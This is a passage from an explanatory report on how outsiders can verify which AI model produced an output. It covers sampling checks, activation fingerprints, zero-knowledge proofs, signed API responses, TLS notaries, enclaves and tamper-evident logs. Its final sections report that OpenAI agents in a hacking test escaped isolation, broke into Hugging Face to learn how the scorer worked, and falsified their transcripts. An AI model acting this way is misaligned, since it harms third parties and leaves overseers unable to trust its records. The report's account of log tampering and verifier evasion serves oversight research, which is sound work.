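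To set the threshold, the auditor first runs the model on trusted hardware and measures how large the average gets when nothing is wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens from an honest run, 985 match and 15 differ by 0.2 each. The average is 0.003. A quantized model might match on 955 tokens and differ by 0.4 on each of the other 45, for an average of 0.018. A threshold of 0.01 would separate the two. These figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic. Karvonen and colleagues found that honest runs matched on more than 98% of tokens, and that runs with small faults often matched on more than 95%.

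### What Token-DiFR detects and misses

The researchers tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations, some honest and some deliberately faulty. They measured detection with AUC, a score on which 1 means perfect separation of honest from faulty runs and 0.5 means guessing, and allowed no more than 1% false alarms.

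Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, roughly the length of a short email. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the model's stored intermediate results. An auditor without the seed can use a simpler check, which measures how improbable the returned tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. When the researchers adjusted a quantized model's temperature so that this average matched the genuine model's, the simpler check did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the substitution, because changing the temperature doesn't make the individual tokens consistent with the seed.

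The results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the auditor had to accept several types of chip as honest. Token-DiFR failed to reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. It also struggled with a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked at random between the model's two highest-scoring options. The simpler check detected both. Either giving more weight to rare large differences or using the same hardware as the provider restored Token-DiFR's performance. Because each measure catches different faults, the researchers recommend running several together.

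An auditor also has to decide which setups count as honest. One widely used serving program ran the correct Qwen model but produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit compression. The researchers left it out of their main honest group. Another auditor might reasonably have included it, but would then have had to tolerate 8-bit compression too.

The reliance on averages is a more serious limit for a reviewer checking one important answer. Suppose the provider changes "unsafe" to "safe" in the example above and lets the model continue normally. The change adds 0.2 at one position and nothing afterwards, because the auditor checks the later tokens against the altered text. The average over a long output would hardly change. Token-DiFR is good evidence about how a service generally runs, but it can miss a single changed word where the model was nearly undecided.

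The client should choose the seed, because a provider that picks its own could generate several answers and report the seed for the one it likes. This requires a provider whose API accepts a seed and whose sampling method is public. At temperature zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so no seed is needed and anyone can already spot-check a provider of an open model. However, a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. The Token-DiFR paper also doesn't test the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them.

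### Matching activations do not prove generation

Activations, the thousands of numbers a model computes at each token, are better evidence of which model produced an output than the text alone. Changing the model changes them slightly, even when the chosen token stays the same. In several methods, the provider sends a compressed record of the activations with each output. The auditor then runs the text through a trusted copy of the model and compares its activations with the record.

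TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues (2025), records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, instead combines all the activations at a token into a few numbers, such as eight, using random weights that both sides generate from a shared seed. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such combinations roughly preserve distances, so two sets of activations that were far apart before compression will probably be far apart afterwards.

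Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed up to 300. It also needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. Unlike Token-DiFR, it works without a shared sampling seed, but the provider has to change its software to record and send the fingerprints.

A match doesn't prove that the model generated the text, because text that an employee typed and then ran through the genuine model also produces a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call a match a proof of *reconstructability*, meaning that the model could process this text and arrive at these activations. Proving that the model generated the text also requires showing that the sampling procedure selected it. Log-probabilities have the same limitation, since a provider can compute them for any text.

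Token-DiFR comes closer because the seed determines which token should score highest at each position. An employee's sentence would usually contain several tokens that score far below the highest. If every token did score highest, the employee would have typed exactly what the model would have written with that seed. The check wouldn't show who typed the words, but for most purposes that wouldn't matter.

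Karvonen and colleagues argue that forging an activation fingerprint would save a cheating provider no money, because the provider would have to run the genuine model over the text anyway. Their own figures weaken this argument. If reading a text is three to five times faster than generating it, a provider could write the answer with a cheap model, run it once through the expensive one, and still save money. Song (2026) calls this "laundering" in *FlashProve-Next*. If the provider kept only the tokens that the expensive model would have sampled, and replaced the others, the result would be legitimate speculative decoding. Verifiers could enforce that condition by checking the sampling as well as the activations.

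### Zero-knowledge proofs

All the recomputation methods require the auditor to have the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a provider show that it ran a particular computation without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights but doesn't disclose them. It then sends each output with a proof, which anyone can check, that the committed weights produced that text from the given input.

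Random tests can let an auditor check a computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the provider says that their product, C, has rows (2, 3) and (4, 7). The auditor picks two numbers at random, say 1 and 2. Multiplying B by (1, 2) gives (2, 3), and multiplying A by that gives (8, 18). Multiplying C by (1, 2) also gives (8, 18), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 7 to a 6, the last step would have given (8, 16). For large matrices, this test takes far less work than the full multiplication, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass if the provider couldn't predict the random numbers. Proof systems apply the same idea to polynomials that encode the whole computation, and add random masks to hide the weights.

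Creating the proof is the slow part. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Karvonen and colleagues repeat the TOPLOC paper's estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. Proving a single pass over the finished text would take far less time, but even 803 seconds is a long time to wait for an answer.

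Proofs now require less computation. FlashProve, a 2026 system by Rinberg and colleagues, handles a model with 400 billion parameters. According to Song, its proofs take roughly 70 to 90 times as long as the model takes to read the same text. But FlashProve and its predecessors prove the outputs of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas providers serve models that use rounded decimals. On long texts the two versions can pick different tokens, so an honest provider can't always prove its own output.

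### What FlashProve-Next claims

In a paper dated November 2026, Song, an independent researcher, presents FlashProve-Next, a system designed to prove what a commercial service ran, including its hidden instructions and reasoning. The system records intermediate results while the model writes its answer. It then commits to the whole record, uses a hash of that commitment to choose pieces of the computation at random, and proves that each chosen piece is correct within a stated allowance for rounding. The provider doesn't know which pieces will be checked until it has committed to all of them, so it can't prepare only those.

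FlashProve-Next checks only a sample, so it tolerates some cheating. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the heavy computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, on every response and still pass. Song acknowledges this and argues that realistic shortcuts, such as quantizing the whole model or sending a request to a cheaper one, affect far more than half. The gap is still large for a reviewer who cares about one word in a verdict, because a provider could change that word and pass.

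This threshold determines the number of checks. If at least half the computation is bad, each random check has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing it, and the chance that 105 checks all miss it is at most 1 in 2^105. A cheat might retry up to 2^64 times to get a selection that misses the bad parts, which raises the chance of success to about 1 in 2^41. The system runs 105 checks on each of three steps (reading the input, computing the output and sampling the tokens), or 315 in all. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 checks, about 6.6 times as many.

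Song measured the full system on Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters:

- An early version made all 315 checks on one response. It took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as generating the response.
- A newer version took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generation. It made 153 checks, gave a weaker guarantee, and relied on the client or an auditor to supply the random choice of pieces. An ordinary processor verified the proof in about 11 seconds.
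- In a smaller test with 12 checks, the verifier accepted one honest response and rejected 13 attacks, including quantized weights, skipped layers and an altered hidden instruction.

The larger tests show much less. A run on a 4-billion-parameter model used only six checks. A test with a 30-billion-parameter model covered only part of the computation, exposed some of the weights, and didn't tie the result to the text the user received. Because proofs currently take so much computing, Song suggests proving about 1% of responses, chosen after the provider has committed to them. Even that would roughly double the computing a service needs.

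The guarantee also depends on cryptographic assumptions, including one that Song describes as a heuristic, and on the serving software staying within its stated rounding limits. If the software exceeds those limits, honest proofs fail, though cheating still doesn't pass. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix computation failed. However, a default setting in PyTorch, a popular AI programming library, exceeded the limits, so a provider that left it on could be unable to prove honest work.

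Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed weights produced the output. A provider could commit to a weak model from the start and sell it under a famous name, and every proof would still be valid. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) demonstrated a related trick, the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a model appears large but most of its weights have almost no effect. Customers would still need evidence, such as independent test results, that the committed model is as good as advertised.

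Outside scrutiny is important for a system this complicated. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified much of the theory, but it has not verified that the working code implements the theory correctly. Song also lists unproven steps in the security of the newer, faster version. The timings and attacks all come from the designer, so a failed attempt by another team to break the system would be stronger evidence that it is secure. Another team could start from the code and raw measurements, which are public.

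### What each method requires

The choice of method depends largely on what the auditor has and what the provider will agree to.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Earlier answers from known models | Nothing special |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted copy or trusted service | Nothing special |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A trusted copy that reveals its scores | Nothing special |
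| Log-probability check | A trusted copy | Return log-probabilities |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the settings and the sampling method | Accept a seed, except at temperature zero |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The weights | Record and send fingerprints |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's commitment and the proof | Commit to the weights and generate proofs |

For an open model, an auditor can download the weights and run a trusted copy without anyone's permission. For a closed model, the auditor usually has to use the official API as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did in their audit. This method can check a reseller but not the company that owns the model, because that company would be supplying the reference answers. An auditor who saved earlier answers could show that the service had changed, but not whether the company had swapped the model, altered a hidden instruction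 or introduced a bug.

The company has the weights, so it can run Token-DiFR on its own traffic and might catch sampling faults like Anthropic's sooner than it would through user complaints. It could also give an outside auditor confidential access to do the same. Without that access or a practical zero-knowledge proof, a customer of a closed model depends on a statement signed by the company or by the hardware that runs the model.

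## What a signed output proves

A screenshot of a model's answer is weak evidence because anyone can edit an image, but it is often all an outside reviewer gets. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) describes companies that send test reports to US health regulators as PDFs, many made from screenshots. Morrison spent 17 years in the federal government and now works for EQTYLab, which sells an alternative.

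A provider's signature is stronger evidence. If valid, it shows that the holder of the provider's secret key vouched that this exact output answered this exact request. A developer can give an auditor the request, the output and the signature, and the auditor can check them without trusting the developer.

That claim is narrow. Suppose a developer asks whether to merge a change to the login code and receives the signed answer "Do not merge". The signature leaves several things open:

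- The answer may be wrong, because the change could be harmless.
- The provider may have added hidden instructions, such as telling the model to reject every change to login code.
- A smaller model than the advertised one may have written the answer. The provider can sign that model's output just as easily.
- The signer may be lying. An employee could type "Do not merge" and sign it.

### How AEX signs an answer

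*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to add signatures to providers' existing APIs. It keeps the provider's normal reply and adds one field that holds the attestation. The signer, which Guan calls the issuer, can be the provider or a trusted gateway, a server that relays requests and answers.

The developer's software first adds a field to the request asking for an attestation. Both sides then put the request into a standard form and compute its hash, called the *request commitment*. They use a standard form because software along the route may reorder the request's fields or change its spacing, which would otherwise change the hash.

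Some gateways also add information, such as a tracking number. AEX therefore lets the developer choose what the hash covers: the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The last option also records which of the chosen fields were absent. Suppose the developer chooses the fields for the model, the messages and the tools the model may use, but sends no tools. If an intermediary adds a tool, the provider computes a different hash and the check fails. The intermediary could still change the temperature unnoticed, because the hash doesn't cover that field.

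The developer's software can also include a *nonce*, a random number used only once, in the request commitment. The issuer returns the nonce with the attestation. Without a nonce, the same request always gives the same hash, so an intermediary could save a signed answer and return it the next time somebody sent that request. Anyone who saw the attestation for a short request could also guess its wording by hashing likely requests until one matched.

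A nonce does not stop an intermediary from forwarding one request several times and keeping the answer it prefers. If the model outputs "safe" 73% of the time, two attempts give a 93% chance of at least one signed "safe". Guan leaves replay checks to the software that verifies the answer, but that software receives only the answer the intermediary kept. To prevent this, the provider would have to refuse to answer the same nonce twice.

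When an answer arrives in one piece, the *output commitment* is a hash of the whole reply without the attestation field. The issuer signs an attestation containing both commitments and the nonce. The developer's software recomputes the two hashes, compares them with the signed ones, and checks the signature against the issuer's public key.

### A stream with a missing chunk

Many services send an answer in chunks while the model is still writing. AEX links the chunks in a *hash chain*, which starts from a value computed from the request. For each chunk, the software hashes the content with its position, then hashes that result with the previous value in the chain. The last value is the output commitment, so it depends on the request and on the content, order and number of the chunks.

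This example reuses the toy hash and keys from the example where "not" changed to "now", with letters again numbered from a = 1 to z = 26. The letters of the request, "Merge?", add up to 48, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 33, so the chain starts at 15. For each chunk, the software multiplies the sum of the chunk's letters by the chunk's position, adds twice the previous chain value, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33.

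| Chunk | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| Do | 1 × 19 + 2 × 15 = 49 | 16 |
| not | 2 × 49 + 2 × 16 = 130 | 31 |
| merge | 3 × 48 + 2 × 31 = 206 | 8 |

The output commitment is 8, and signing it with the provider's secret key gives 2.

An intermediary now drops the second chunk, and the developer reads "Do merge". The developer's software gets 16 for "Do", as the provider did. It then treats "merge" as the second chunk and calculates 2 × 48 + 2 × 16 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29. Cubing the signature, which is 2, gives 8. The signature is genuine, but the provider signed 8 and the received text gives 29, so the comparison fails. A real attestation also lists the number of chunks, so the software would find two where the issuer had counted three. Guan recommends labelling this result "tampered".

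The failure appears late because the final attestation arrives with the last chunk. By then the developer has read "Do merge", and an agent harness that acts on text as it arrives may already have merged the change. In longer answers, the issuer can add checkpoints, which are signed chain values partway through, and the next checkpoint after a gap would expose it.

If the connection breaks before the last chunk, "merge", arrives, the final attestation is missing too, and the software reports that the answer is cut short. If an earlier checkpoint passed, the developer still knows that the text up to that point is genuine. An intermediary could also strip out every attestation, so the developer can mark the attestation as required. The developer's software should then reject any answer without one.

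### Permitted changes

Some changes along the route are legitimate, such as when a company's gateway adds a security policy to the prompt or a filter deletes a sentence from the answer. In AEX, each trusted intermediary signs a receipt with the hash before the change, the hash after it, and a label for the rule it applied. The "after" hash in one receipt must equal the "before" hash in the next, so the receipts form a chain from the original to the final version.

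Suppose a filter again deletes "An empty password gets past it" from a longer review. The developer would learn from a receipt that the text had changed, who had changed it and under which rule, but still couldn't read the missing sentence or tell whether removing it was justified. An issuer also can't combine these receipts with checkpoints, because a checkpoint covers the original stream and the developer receives an edited one.

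The evidence that AEX works comes from a prototype that Guan ran on a single computer, with a simulated provider in place of a language model. All 60 automated tests passed, including some with altered or truncated answers. In 100 timed runs covering five kinds of request, the median time to verify an answer ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. Signing would probably add little delay in practice, since the hashes and signatures are standard ones. The tests are much weaker evidence that AEX would work with real gateways, busy networks and software written by other people.

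AEX follows the format of OpenAI's API, but Guan reports no trial with OpenAI or any other large provider. In March 2026 Guan wrote that APIs still offered "little direct evidence" that an answer corresponds to the request. Zhang and colleagues, who audited the unofficial resellers, had called for official services where researchers could confirm which model they were using. A signature in a provider's reply may have another purpose. Anthropic's API, for example, signs blocks of reasoning so that Anthropic can recognise them when a developer sends them back. A reviewer can check the provider's documentation to see what a signature covers.

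### Proving what a website sent

A developer can get some evidence without the provider's help, but a recording of an encrypted API session doesn't prove what the server sent. Commercial APIs use TLS, the encryption behind "https", which checks the server's identity at the start of the session. After that, the developer and the server authenticate every message with the same secret key, so the developer could write a false answer and authenticate it exactly as the server would. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) therefore calls a session that somebody ran alone no more convincing than a screenshot.

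TLSNotary, a project of the Ethereum Foundation, adds a second party, the notary, to the session. The notary and the developer's computer operate the connection jointly, and neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the text. Afterwards it signs a commitment to what passed over the connection, and the developer can show a reviewer all or part of the exchange. The connection looks ordinary to the provider.

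If no notary took part in a session, a developer who later finds a strange answer in the log can't use this method to prove that the provider sent it. A reviewer who is online during the session can act as the notary and rely on nobody else. Anyone who checks the result later has to trust the notary, because the notary and the developer could have invented the session together.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested TLSNotary on commercial language models. They wanted to let outsiders check an AI agent's output even if the person running the agent is dishonest. They sent 500-byte messages, received replies of about 1 kilobyte, and measured the delay in seconds.

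| Model | Direct call | First message with a notary | 32nd message with a notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically below a factor of three. That holds for the first message, but by the 32nd it was above three for four of the five models. Each request repeats the whole conversation so far, so the notary has more data to process each time. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older messages to shorten the conversation. A few extra seconds would hardly matter for a code review, but the upload limit might, because the public notary they tried accepted only 4 kilobytes per session, which is less than many source files.

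The GPT-4o test went through RedPill, another company's service. A proof of that session would show what RedPill's server returned, but not that OpenAI's model wrote it, because a web-session proof identifies the server and not what runs behind it. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the API behaves correctly. They also note that a dishonest host could present an old proof as new, or run several sessions and show only one.

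The software is unfinished. According to TLSNotary's *Introduction*, it supports only version 1.2 of TLS, although version 1.3 has existed since 2018. The project's roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists work on 1.3 as paused and a 1.0 release of the software as still to come. The tool could not verify answers from a provider that switched off TLS 1.2.

### Share links, content credentials and watermarks

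Some chat services, including ChatGPT, let users create a share link, which publishes a conversation on the provider's own site. A share link is far better evidence than a screenshot because the reviewer reads the text from the provider rather than from the person making the claim. It shows that the provider's site now presents the conversation as genuine. The page may not include instructions that the user or the provider gave the model beforehand. If someone deletes the page, the link no longer works as evidence unless a third party has kept a reliable copy.

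C2PA is a standard for recording the history of images, video and other media files. Software that creates or edits a file can attach a signed record, called a content credential, that includes a hash of the content. An image generator could attach one to record that it made a particular picture. Guan notes that C2PA covers the history of a media file, not an exchange of requests and answers. It offers little help with chat text, because copying a paragraph out of the chat window leaves the signed record behind.

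A text watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to split the possible tokens into two halves at each position, then makes one half slightly more likely. Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the expected number, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

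A positive watermark test is good evidence that a model with the matching key wrote much of the text, but poor evidence about any particular word. Changing "not" to "now" would alter the count of marked words by one or two, and the text would still pass. An answer such as "Do not merge" is too short to carry a detectable mark, and heavy rewriting can remove the mark from a longer one. The test also doesn't show what request the model was answering.

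| Evidence | Who must cooperate | What a valid result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signed API response | The provider or a trusted gateway | The signer vouched for this answer to this request |
| Web-session proof | A notary, during the session | A particular server sent this reply |
| Share link | The provider that hosts the page | The provider presents this conversation as genuine |
| Content credential | The maker of the software that created or edited the file | The signer vouched for this file and its recorded history |
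| Text watermark | The provider, while the model writes | A model with the secret key probably wrote much of the text |

In a dispute over one sentence, a signed response is the most useful of these kinds of evidence. If the provider doesn't sign its responses, a web-session proof is the best substitute. A watermark is more useful for questions like whether a student's essay came from a chatbot.

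### Answers from attested hardware

Unlike these methods, a trusted execution environment can show which weights the provider used, because the signature comes from hardware that has measured the software. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system built this way for people who want to use a model on each other's private data. In one example, Alice holds a patient's notes, and Bob wants to know whether the symptoms fit stable angina, a heart condition. Bob mustn't see the notes, but he needs to know that the model used them.

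The system produces a chain of signed statements:

1. The hardware attests to the software that it has loaded, using a key protected inside the chip. The signed statement includes a nonce from the person checking. Certificates from the manufacturer show that the chip is genuine.
2. The software creates a signing key of its own inside the enclave, and the hardware vouches for it once. Later signatures use this key because it is much faster.
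3. The software hashes the model's weights and signs the result.
4. It does the same for Alice's notes.
5. The model answers Bob's question. The software hashes the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the statements about the weights and the notes, and the answer, all together, and signs the result.
6. A second model checks the answer for private details and rewrites it if it finds any. The software signs a statement for each of these operations, tied to the statement about the original answer.

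If someone swapped the weights or the notes, the statement about the answer and everything after it would no longer match. Bob can hash his own question and the answer he received. He can't hash Alice's notes or a secret system prompt, so he compares their hashes with the ones the owners published beforehand. A match shows that the model used the notes Alice had committed to, though she could still have made them up.

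The system can also cover many people with one hardware signature. Suppose A, B, C and D each ask a question. The software hashes each person's question and answer, combines the hashes in pairs, and combines the two results into a single hash, which the hardware signs. To check her own answer, C needs only D's hash and the combined hash for A and B, so she learns nothing about what the others asked.

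Duddu and He tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. Hashing the weights took about a minute and happened only once, at startup. In the application where Bob questions Alice's document, hashing and signing each answer added at most 0.13% to the running time, or about 0.005% with the faster key. The privacy check took far longer, at 8.6 seconds per answer and another 29.4 seconds when the system had to rewrite one. In earlier benchmarks, running a model inside an enclave added less than 7% overhead, which is low compared with zero-knowledge proofs.

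The enclave's low overhead comes with a weaker guarantee. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed certain rules, whereas the enclave's software only hashes whatever the model's code outputs. If Anthropic's 2025 faults had occurred inside an enclave, the answers with stray Thai characters would have carried valid attestations, although investigators could have confirmed exactly which software produced them.

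### Private Cloud Compute

A hash of the software is useful to outsiders only if they can find out what that software does. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is a large deployed attempt to make that possible. In a 2024 statement reposted by a reader on the German technology site ComputerBase, Apple promised that its devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect each release on a Mac, start it in a virtual machine, and check that the public log of releases is consistent. Apple released the source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the compiled programs for the rest.

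Apple first ran Private Cloud Compute entirely on its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a 2026 post, announces that the service will also run on Google's cloud, with Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still approves all the software, and its devices reject any other software. The post says that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period, so attestations from the first weeks may have proved less than later ones.

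Apple designed these checks to protect the user's privacy. The device examines the server before sending the request, and none of Apple's five requirements gives the user a signed answer to show to an auditor. One of them, stateless computation, means that the servers keep no user data after they respond. This protects privacy, but it also leaves Apple without a copy to settle a later dispute about what the model wrote. A provider could combine the two approaches by attesting to the software and then signing each answer with a key that exists only inside the enclave, as Duddu and He do.

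### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the key inside the chip staying secret. Grigor and colleagues warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to attacks that extract keys. Duddu and He say their design does not cover side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

University researchers published several practical attacks in October 2025. In one, called TEE.fail, they attached fairly cheap equipment to a server's memory, extracted attestation keys, and used them to produce false attestations that passed verification. Someone with such a key can run any software while attesting to the approved version, and the reviewer's check would still succeed.

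Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to prevent attacks that require physical access to the machine. That is a fair answer for a customer worried about hackers on the internet, since data centres control who can touch their servers. It's much less reassuring for a reviewer checking the provider, because the provider, or the cloud company it rents from, has physical access.

Apple says it does not rely on enclave technology alone to stop attackers with privileged access. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestations that rest on at least two separate hardware vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough for an attack. It also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service, which should make it harder to add a doctored server unnoticed. These measures would make an attack considerably more difficult, but outsiders still rely on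 Apple and Google to run the data centres as described. Apple (2026) offers some outside assurance on this in a report with the auditors Ernst & Young, which covers its controls over provisioning the service from May 2025 to April 2026.

Grigor and colleagues reduce the damage in another way. An enclave can relay requests to an ordinary API and sign what passes through, which added only about 1% to 20% to the delay in most of their tests. But the relay handles everything in plain text, including passwords and private prompts. A notary inside an enclave has no access to the text, so a broken chip would expose the notary's signing key but not the conversation. Their trading agent used the relay for public market prices and a notary for the model's decisions. A decision took 5.8 seconds with the notary and 4.2 seconds through the relay.

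### Someone has to hold the key

All of these schemes assume that some key holder is honest and has kept the key safe. That key holder is the issuer in AEX, the notary in TLSNotary, and the chip's manufacturer in an enclave. Even with a zero-knowledge proof, someone has to vouch that the committed weights are those of the advertised model.

A reviewer has to decide whose keys to accept before checking any signature. AEX lets software look up an issuer's public key at a standard web address, but a dishonest reseller can publish a key at its own address and put valid signatures on false answers. Guan recommends accepting only issuers on an approved list, or only those whose address matches the API the developer meant to call.

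Reviewers can also spread the risk by requiring signatures from several notaries, as TLSNotary suggests, so that a cheat would have to corrupt all or most of them. Suppose five notaries each have a 10% chance of being willing to cheat, and the reviewer requires three signatures. If the notaries are independent, the chance that at least three would cheat is about 0.9%. But if all five run on the same chip and its key leaks, they fail together, and requiring more signatures doesn't help.

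## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

A reviewer can use a signature to authenticate a single answer, but an agent that works for several hours produces a transcript with thousands of entries. To find out what the agent did, the reviewer must be able to trust the whole transcript.

A record can be incomplete even if every entry in it is unaltered. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test, and someone later removes the entry for that deletion. Every remaining entry is still exactly as the harness wrote it. If someone instead changes the entry to read "run test", the record still has every entry, but one is false.

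### A chain of three entries

The hash chain that protects the chunks of a streamed answer can also link the entries in a log. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source program by Brian Kuan that does this for AI agents. The program writes one line for each action and includes in it a hash of the previous line.

The toy hash from earlier shows what such a chain can detect. Letters again run from a = 1 to z = 26. For each entry, the software adds the letter values to twice the previous hash, divides by 33, and keeps the remainder as the new hash.

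| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| read | 28 + 2 × 0 = 28 | 28 |
| delete | 51 + 2 × 28 = 107 | 8 |
| merge | 48 + 2 × 8 = 64 | 31 |

Suppose someone changes "delete" to "test", whose letters add up to 64. The second calculation becomes 64 + 2 × 28 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 21, but the log still lists 8. If the editor changes the 8 to 21, the third entry's hash should then be 24, but the log lists 31.

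Removing the last entry is easier. The entries "read" and "delete", with the hashes 28 and 8, still form a valid chain, so a reviewer who receives only those two cannot tell that a merge followed.

A more careful editor can hide the change to the second entry by recalculating every later hash. The resulting chain, 28, 21, 24, is as consistent as the original. Help Net Security makes this point about deletions, but claims that a chain kept by its owner still proves that nobody altered an entry. That claim is too strong, because the owner can recalculate the hashes after an edit just as easily as after a deletion.

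The remedy for both problems is a witness, a party outside the record-keeper's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. In this example, the witness would hold a count of 3 and a hash of 31. The recalculated chain ends in 24, and the shortened chain has two entries and ends in 8, so neither matches the witness's record. The witness doesn't need to see the contents of the entries. It can't restore a missing entry, but its count shows how many are missing.

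A witness can vouch only for what existed when it last looked. If it stores the numbers at noon and again at one o'clock, the record-keeper can remove an entry written at 12:10 before the second visit. It also can't detect an action that the software never logged. And the witness has to be independent of the record-keeper, since a company that acts as its own witness gives its customers no extra assurance. (Kuan hopes to pay for his project by selling a witness service, so he has an interest in this argument, but it is correct.)

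### Public append-only logs

Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the web. A browser recognises a website by its certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google's sites. Google's engineers then helped design public logs of certificates, so that website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

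These logs are *append-only*, meaning their operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. They combine hashes in pairs, like the system in which one hardware signature covered four people's questions. Suppose a log contains entries A and B, and a witness stores their combined hash. The operator then adds C and D, so the new overall hash combines the hash for A and B with the hash for C and D. The operator sends the witness the hash for C and D, and the witness combines it with the stored one. If the result equals the new overall hash, A and B are still there and unchanged. For a log with a billion entries, this kind of check takes about 30 hashes.

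A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show each to different people. To catch this, witnesses have to compare the hashes they received.

The logs cannot detect a certificate that nobody submitted. Chrome and Safari therefore reject certificates that come without a log's signed promise to include them, which makes an unlogged certificate of little use to an attacker. An agent harness could similarly refuse to carry out an action until an outside log had accepted an entry for it. For privacy, a public log of agents' actions would probably have to contain only hashes.

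### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation that followed is an unusually detailed test of how far outsiders can trust a real record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

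The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs because the specified flaw didn't allow it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

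The agents had found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running this check. Because the agents believed it was, they still had a reason to falsify their records, and at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' collection expressed a clear interest in doing so. A looser definition gave estimates of around 50%.

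### What the investigators received

The investigators made three two-day visits to OpenAI's premises. They had planned only the first, which ended on 31 July. OpenAI initially gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board, and later gave them about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board. The full copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

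OpenAI's staff had picked those first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On their second visit, from 5 to 6 August, the investigators checked how much this selection covered. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which were about the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of the 15 to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then checked about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. OpenAI estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

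The investigators said in their draft that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI invited them back for 15 and 16 August. This time it used a much simpler selection rule and provided all 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board in ExploitGym runs by the two models involved, from 7 to 13 July. With the earlier selection, which partly overlapped, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts. All included the raw reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

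The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the published account would have left this out.

### How they estimated completeness

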